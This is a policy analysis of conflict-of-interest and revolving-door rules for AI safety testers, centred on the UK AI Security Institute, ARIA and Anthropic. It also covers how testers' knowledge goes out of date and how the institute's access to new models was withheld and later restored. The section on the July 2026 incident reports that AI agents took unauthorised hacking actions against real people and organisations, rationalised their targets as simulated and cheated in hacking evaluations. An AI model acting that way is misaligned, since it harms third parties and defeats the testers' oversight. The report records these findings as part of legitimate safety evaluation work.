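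Matt Clifford's new role at Anthropic became public on 2 September, while he was chair of ARIA. Two days later, in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called it a global lobbying role and a clear conflict of interest. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too large for recusal. Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep his new role from becoming a distraction for ARIA.

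McDonald let him stay until 6 November under tighter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the conditions.

McDonald did not say what conflict would be too large for recusal to resolve. One test is how much of the job would be left after recusal. Many decisions about AI research could help or hurt Anthropic, and a chair who stepped aside from all of them might have little left to do at ARIA. Neither letter gives evidence that Clifford favoured the company. Still, the arrangement officials had approved lasted only four days after it became public, which is a reason to publish such assessments before the new job begins.

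### Second signatures and published reasons

An agency can require two people to sign each important decision. Suppose one official in ten would go easy on a company that might hire her. If officials' attitudes are unrelated, both signers would go easy on it in only one pair in a hundred. If both came from the same lab, or hope to work there, the figure could be close to one in ten. The second signer should therefore have a different background and different career plans. Moving inspectors between sites also helps, because a new inspector has no friends at the site yet.

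Publishing the reasons for a decision discourages favours that an official would struggle to defend in writing. It is less effective against faults that nobody looked for, since they won't appear in the published reasons. Some reasons are also too dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon. An agency could show those reasons to cleared staff at another agency and publish a summary.

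### Leaving a government job in Britain

The UK's rules depend on the job a person is leaving.

| Last post | Who decides on the new job | How long the rules apply | Usual restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, whose advice former ministers must follow | 2 years | No lobbying for 2 years; Cabinet members wait at least 3 months |
| Permanent secretary or director general | The prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | 2 years | No lobbying for 2 years; permanent secretaries wait at least 3 months |
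| Director or deputy director | The department | 2 years | Case by case, if the person has certain links to the new employer |
| More junior staff, probably including most of AISI's researchers | The department | Usually 1 year | Case by case, if the person has certain links to the new employer |

The row for ministers comes from the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* and the others from the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. Clifford's case was different because he was a part-time chair who took a second job while still in post. The conditions in McDonald's letter covered only his remaining time at ARIA.

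A tester who wanted to join a frontier lab would almost certainly have to apply for approval. The rules require this of anyone who has had official dealings with the new employer in the past two years or has seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. The department could then approve the move, impose a waiting period or bar her from certain work.

The guidance to the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* says that officials should not normally join a sector for which they had regulatory responsibility. AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether this covers its testers. The guidance also treats a return to a former profession as less risky. This makes it easier to take a temporary government job, but someone who always planned to go back to a lab may have had the most reason to stay on good terms with it.

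Departments can restrict contact without delaying the new job. Matthew Cain, interim digital chief of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), left for Amazon Web Services in January 2025. The CPS's *Business Appointment Rules* page records that he may not deal with the CPS on Amazon's behalf for two years. A similar ban would stop a former tester from arguing a lab's case to AISI, but not from telling the lab's engineers which attacks AISI tends to try. Her duty of confidentiality should prevent that, but AISI would have trouble finding out if she broke it.

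### Sunak and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, left office in July 2024. The following year he asked for advice on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then handled such requests, gave its reasoning in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

The committee did not think the job could reasonably look like a reward. Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met the company once at a roundtable, though he may also have come across it at larger events. Fourteen months had passed, and both the government and AI policy had changed. ACOBA was more concerned that he might give Anthropic unfair access to the government, and it set these conditions:

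- He must not use privileged information from his time in office.
- Until two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids and contracts.
- For the same period, he may advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not where this conflicts with his work as prime minister.

The two years ran from the day Sunak left office, not the day he joined Anthropic, so they ended in July 2026, about ten months after the advice. The condition on privileged information has no end date, but it relies heavily on his honesty because outsiders cannot hear what he tells the company. He said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife founded, which reduces his own incentive but not what Anthropic gains from his experience.

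ACOBA's point about the passage of time also applies to technical staff. If AISI changes its tests every few months, a former tester's knowledge of them will soon be out of date, so a short wait may protect the agency almost as well as a long one.

### Who enforces the rules?

ACOBA has since closed. *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025) reports that on 13 October 2025 the Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior officials and the Independent Adviser took over its work on former ministers. Departments still decide everyone else's cases, so AISI's parent department would decide those of most AISI testers.

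The main penalty for breaking the rules is publicity. The Commission publishes breaches on its website and in its annual report, but the rules do not mention fines. The government would need new legislation to make a former minister repay severance pay, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The new Ethics and Integrity Commission cannot investigate individual cases or enforce standards, as Local Government Lawyer points out. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission urged the government to consider penalties, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). The rules may also change, since the Civil Service Commission began asking for suggestions in June (Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026)).

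US law is much harsher. Someone who breaks the federal rules can go to prison for up to a year, or five years if the breach was wilful. A court can also impose a civil penalty of $50,000 or the amount the person received, whichever is greater.

### What US officials did to avoid a ban

Former federal employees may never contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer about matters they personally worked on. For one year, senior employees also may not contact the agency about any matter, or represent or advise foreign entities. These one-year bans apply only above a certain base salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. Within these limits, senior employees can start a new job at once and give advice behind the scenes.

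Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used the threshold to find out how much officials care about their prospects in industry. They collected about 22 million yearly pay records for 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they compared the distribution of salaries with the smooth curve they would expect without the ban, allowing for the usual clusters at the top of pay grades.

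Salaries bunched just below the threshold at 33 of the 166 agencies. These included the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, but not the Federal Aviation Administration or the Energy Department. At the 33 agencies, about half of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold kept their pay below it. Some gave up as much as $6,400 a year, which is 7.4% of the average salary at those agencies but about 4% of the pay of someone near the threshold.

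The bunching is unlikely to be a coincidence. The SEC's staff were exempt until 2014, and their salaries bunched only after the exemption ended. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found bunching at only two agencies. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also kept their pay below the level that triggers a one-year ban on lobbying their former employers.

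The ban can discourage good employees from taking promotions even when nobody resigns over it. Employees who bunched just below the threshold had earned nearly 30% more promotions than comparable colleagues over their careers, but accepted fewer as they neared it. An agency with such a rule may therefore struggle to fill senior posts with its best people. AISI could have a milder version of this problem, because a researcher at its top technical level who became a deputy director would take a pay cut and probably come under the exit rules for two years instead of one.

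Kalmenovitz and colleagues also looked at 609 SEC lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold. After the ban began in 2014, those just above the threshold brought more enforcement actions than those just below it. This suggests that hopes of an industry job had made some lawyers lenient, contrary to most earlier research on the SEC. However, the lawyers had some control over which side of the threshold they were on. The share below it rose from 64% to 94%, so the few who remained above it may have been unusually committed to enforcement.

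### Would longer bans help?

To estimate the effects of other policies, Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted a model to the payroll data from the agencies with bunching.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the cost to officials of being lenient, through closer monitoring | −50.2% | −4.1% |

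The figure in the last row mostly reflects the model's assumption that the cost of leniency rises with its square, which means that doubling that cost roughly halves the leniency an official chooses. The figure does not show that any real form of monitoring would work so well, and it is not a strong case for monitoring officials in post instead of restricting them afterwards.

The small effect of a longer ban is easier to believe because one year is a small part of a career. In the earlier example, an official who thought a strictness of 6 was right chose 5 in the hope of a job worth $2 million. If a one-year wait reduced the job's value by a tenth, she would choose 5.1.

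The effect on recruitment may not carry over to AI. The model includes the number of recruits but not their quality, and its ban restricts contact with the agency, not employment. People would lose more under a rule that stopped them from taking the new job at all.

### The price of a year's wait

Suppose a researcher spends two years at AISI on its top salary of £145,000 and must then wait a year, unpaid, before starting her next job. The wait costs her a year's pay in that job. The first two salaries in this table are assumptions, and the third is the $2 million package used as an example earlier.

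| Next job | Salary | Cost of the wait as a share of two years' AISI pay |
|---|---|---|
| University | £60,000 | 21% |
| Technology company | £300,000 | 103% |
| Frontier lab | £1.49 million | 513% |

If the researcher could have spent those two years at the frontier lab, joining AISI had already cost her about £2.7 million. The wait brings the total to about £4.2 million.

If the rule covered only jobs at frontier labs, it would not affect people planning to return to a university or an intelligence agency. They would still apply, as would wealthy researchers and those who care enough about AI risk to accept the loss. AISI would be more likely to lose young researchers without savings. Someone who needs £35,000 a year to live on would have to save £17,500 a year after tax during a two-year stay, which would be hard on AISI's lowest technical salary of £65,000. AISI would also lose people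 who are unsure what they want to do next, since they would be giving up an option they might need.

There is little direct evidence on how such rules affect technical recruits. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer new candidates ran for US state legislatures after states passed revolving-door laws. The drop was particularly large among independents and moderates, and sitting legislators became less likely to leave. Kalmenovitz and colleagues review research which found that state utility commissioners under such laws served shorter terms and had trouble finding private-sector jobs. An AI tester's choices differ from a politician's, but both results suggest that a ban changes who applies as well as how many.

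An agency could pay people while they wait. The UK rules allow this if the department cannot find them other work, though it must consult the Cabinet Office. In the earlier example of an agency with 100 technical posts, 44 people left each year. If 11 of them went to frontier labs, paying each £145,000 for a year would cost about £1.6 million, or 2.4% of AISI's funding. People without savings could then afford to wait, but the payment would replace only about a tenth of the pay from a $2 million job.

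The wait before joining industry need not be the same for everyone. De Chiara and Schwarz favour a conditional restriction over a complete ban, because officials may accept lower pay if they expect a good job later. A testing body could require a paid wait only for directors and for staff who have seen several labs' secrets, and let an engineer who maintained its computers join a lab the next day.

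## Keeping knowledge current

A former tester's knowledge of AISI's methods soon goes out of date, which is one reason a short cooling-off period may be long enough. The knowledge of a tester who stays also goes out of date. Someone who joins an agency from a frontier lab knows how the newest models are made, but that knowledge ages as the lab's work continues.

### What ages and what lasts

Some of a practitioner's knowledge ages much faster than the rest. The time spans in this table are rough judgements.

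| Knowledge | Example | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and current methods | A trick that gets past a model's safeguards | Weeks or months |
| Who is doing what | Which team at a lab decides on releases | A year or two |
| A site's equipment | How a laboratory's fans restart after a power cut | Until someone changes it |
| Experimental judgement | Asking whether a test used the configuration that will be used in practice | Decades |
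| How organisations hide or overlook problems | A serious fault that shrinks to a bland one-line summary | Decades |

An inspector who moved from Davis-Besse to a reactor cooled by liquid sodium could still keep asking why the filters were clogging until someone found the cause, even though what she had learned about boric acid would not apply there.

Long experience can also mislead. Most people in the nuclear industry expected boric acid to dry into harmless crystals, and years of seeing them would have strengthened that belief. An agency therefore benefits from pairing a veteran with someone who has recently done the work.

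### How fast skills lose value

Some of the best evidence that technical skills go out of date comes from graduates' pay. In a 2018 working paper, later published as *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start on higher pay than other graduates, but lose more than half of that advantage in their first ten years of work.

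Deming and Noray used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers' requirements changed. They describe workers gaining new skills on the job while their older skills go out of date. Pay rises less with experience in occupations that change quickly, and many graduates leave those occupations as they get older.

If the pay advantage halved over ten years, it would shrink by about 7% a year. A graduate would lose 13% of it during a two-year appointment at AISI and 38% during the seven years an NRC resident may spend at one plant. The advantage also shrinks when other graduates' pay catches up, so these percentages do not measure lost knowledge. The advantage did not decline in the same way for pure sciences such as biology. That is mildly encouraging for an agency that employs microbiologists, although many biology graduates go into medicine, which raises their pay later.

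People also lose skills they don't use, even when their field doesn't change. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 publications. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than before, which is below roughly 92% of people who had no such gap. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. An inspector with ten years of laboratory work would probably lose less than someone who had learned a task for an experiment.

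### A hundredfold in two years

AI changes much faster than most technical fields. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, it would grow about 100-fold during a two-year post.

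The hundredfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's measure was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. It therefore doubled about every 4.2 months, which would give a 52-fold increase over two years.

Either way, the figure measures models, not how quickly staff knowledge decays. Much of what a tester knows about designing experiments will still apply after two years, but her tests go out of date faster. If every new model can finish a one-hour task, one-hour tasks can no longer show which model is more capable, and someone has to write harder ones.

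### Reactors change more slowly

An NRC inspector has much more time to keep her knowledge current. The Davis-Besse plant has used the same basic design since the 1970s, and a reactor's first licence lasts 40 years. Most of what a resident inspector learns about the plant in her first two years will still be true in her seventh.

Inspecting advanced reactors will require knowledge that few of the NRC's inspectors have. The large plants they inspect now are all cooled by ordinary water. In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten fluoride salt, and the company TerraPower has designed a plant in Wyoming that uses liquid sodium. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so an inspector has to look for different leaks and fire hazards.

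Practical knowledge of sodium coolant is old but still valid. The last US test reactors to use it shut down by the mid-1990s, and the Energy Department, not the NRC, oversaw them. An engineer who was 30 when the last one closed is now in her sixties. The NRC has years between an application and the start of operation to learn from these engineers while they are still available. But it is preparing for these designs at the same time as it moves some regional inspectors into licensing and gives its resident inspectors more specialist work.

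### Doing research in-house

An agency can keep its staff up to date by having them do research as well as review other people's. AISI does a lot of its own research, and some of its results have shown that common testing methods were inadequate.

Evaluators usually limit how much computing an AI agent may use on a task. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the limit changed both the capability that testers measured and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. A tester who kept the old limits could have underestimated every new model. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A high score may mean that a model found a way around the task, so testers have to read the record of what it did.

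AISI's staff learned these results before other agencies could read them, and they know which parts of the experiments were difficult. They also build their own tools, including Inspect, testing software that evaluators in several countries use.

In-house research takes people away from testing, and researchers may prefer questions that lead to good publications. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff and advise it not to become a research funder. But AISI already funds research, and in February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects. An agency could check whether its research is worth the time by counting how often a result has changed one of its own tests.

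### The July 2026 incident

In-house research can also create a research hazard. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given several models a hacking challenge, deliberately allowing them to use the open internet and disabling some of their safety filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

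AISI then studied the failure by recreating the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take such behaviour seriously even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

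AISI might not have gained this useful knowledge by reading developers' reports. But an agency that runs dangerous experiments needs someone else to inspect it, as does CDC, which both regulates laboratories and owns some. AISI published its own account of the incident a week later and has since changed its security, but that account does not replace an outside inspection.

### Keeping up laboratory skills

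Some regulators of biological work have their own laboratories. Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness licenses and inspects organisations that hold dangerous biological materials. It also helps run the country's response to biological attacks, which includes analysing suspicious samples, so its inspectors have colleagues who still handle pathogens. The US Food and Drug Administration employs "researcher-reviewers", who both run laboratory studies and assess applications for vaccines and other biological products.

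The Danish centre belongs to the Statens Serum Institut, a public health institute that itself works with pathogens. This gives the centre practical skill but also a conflict of interest, so another body would have to lead inspections of the institute.

An agency without its own laboratory can send its inspectors back to work in an outside one. For example, a select agent inspector could spend four weeks a year in a BSL-3 laboratory that studies tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent, so she could practise at a laboratory her program does not oversee, using ventilation and protective equipment similar to those in the laboratories she inspects. Four weeks each would take 9% of the working time of the 57 inspectors estimated earlier, and the agency would need about six more people to make up for it.

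The equivalent is harder to arrange in AI. A tester could practise at a university or a non-profit without feeling obliged to a frontier lab, but few of them can afford to train a model as large as a frontier lab's. She would learn more by visiting a frontier lab, but that would raise the same problems as a secondment.

Refresher training, such as the Select Agent Program's courses for experienced inspectors, is a cheaper way to keep knowledge current. It works best against forgetting and helps less when the field has changed, because the trainers may not know the new methods either.

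### What access adds

Testers cannot stay current through research if they can't get the models. AISI can study open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester restricted to open models would therefore have been roughly four to seven months behind on hacking, or one to two doublings at METR's rate.

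The loss would be smaller for closed models that go on general sale, since AISI could test them after release, though probably with their safeguards on. It could no longer test them in the weeks before release, when a developer can most easily fix a fault. It would also have no access to models such as Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers, despite their access, do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. They can keep learning how models behave, but a recruit's knowledge of how a lab makes them starts to go out of date when she joins, and AISI has no direct way to update it.

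### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let the UK's AISI test the model beforehand, though it had given similar American organisations access. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

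Anthropic at first gave no public reason for skipping the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government did not criticise the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The spokesperson added that AISI had carried out pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the previous week.

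A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it. But Anthropic's launch announcement had described Mythos 5.1 as available only to US organisations and mentioned working with the government to widen access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

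The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Washington had controlled foreigners' access before. In June the Commerce Department barred all non-US nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*).

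AISI got its access back 17 days after Politico's report, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. This was about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the change on 12 October and said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

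### Would a legal power help?

In 2024 a different Commons committee was already concerned by reports that AISI could not get access to some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, Tech Monitor reported.

In August 2026, before the dispute, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if necessary (IT Pro's *Reports*). The day after he announced that access had been restored, MPs questioned the companies and Henry de Zoete, who was by then AISI's director. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models or the disclosure of incidents. It listed the lack of a legal power over access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

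Such a power would help if a company chose to refuse, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. The US government could also forbid a company to comply, as its export controls in June showed. The committee pointed out that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

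Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such episodes and called it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on AISI for longer than two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web. If he is right, CAISI cannot fully replace the expertise lost when AISI is unable to test a model.

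### How dependence can soften a tester

An agency that relies on a company's goodwill may be lenient even if none of its staff wants a job in industry. Suppose it values publishing a damaging finding at 1 point and early access to the company's next model at 10. If it expects publication to reduce the chance of access by more than 10 percentage points, it will do better to keep quiet. Recusal and cooling-off periods do not change this calculation, because the agency itself has the conflict of interest.

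An agency that relies on a company for access to its models could, without suppressing any findings, wait to report a fault until the company has fixed it, choose milder words, or study subjects that embarrass nobody. Each choice might seem reasonable to the person making it, since losing access would leave the agency knowing less about the next model.

AISI's publications are some evidence against this. On 28 September, while the American request was still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It published its investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, 11 days after Narayan announced that access had been restored. An agency anxious to please either company could have delayed. But AISI also shares findings privately, and outsiders cannot see what it decided not to publish.

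The government's mild response to the dispute is harder to interpret. The response may have been meant to protect AISI's access, or the government may already have known that the decision came from Washington, in which case criticising Anthropic would have been pointless.

Agreements could reduce the pressure by covering a fixed period, such as two years, instead of one model at a time. They could also specify in advance what the agency will publish and when. A company could still refuse to renew, but it would have fewer opportunities to punish the agency for a particular finding.

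### Turnover

AISI cannot see how the labs train their models, so new recruits from the labs are one of its few sources of that knowledge. Short fixed terms regularly free up posts for them. The table shows the effect of different term lengths at an agency with 100 posts, assuming that everyone arrives straight from the field, serves the full term and is replaced immediately, and that arrivals are spread evenly over time.

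| Fixed term | Average time since leaving the field | Departures a year | Staff who were there 18 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 50 | 25% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 25 | 63% |
| 7 years | 3.5 years | 14 | 79% |

Cutting the term from four years to two halves the average age of the staff's outside knowledge. It also doubles the number of people who leave each year, many of whom will be considering jobs at the companies whose models they test. If everyone at AISI served exactly two years, nobody who dealt with the July 2026 incident would still be there in August 2028. The next team could read the incident report, but would not remember what the first signs looked like or which explanations had seemed convincing at the time.

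An agency can keep permanent staff for knowledge that lasts and use short appointments for knowledge that goes out of date quickly. The NRC can keep a large permanent core because the plants it regulates change slowly, while AISI needs more newcomers. AISI's permanent staff would remember how companies had behaved, but they would have to rely on recent arrivals from the labs to understand how the latest models are made, and many of those arrivals may be planning to go back.
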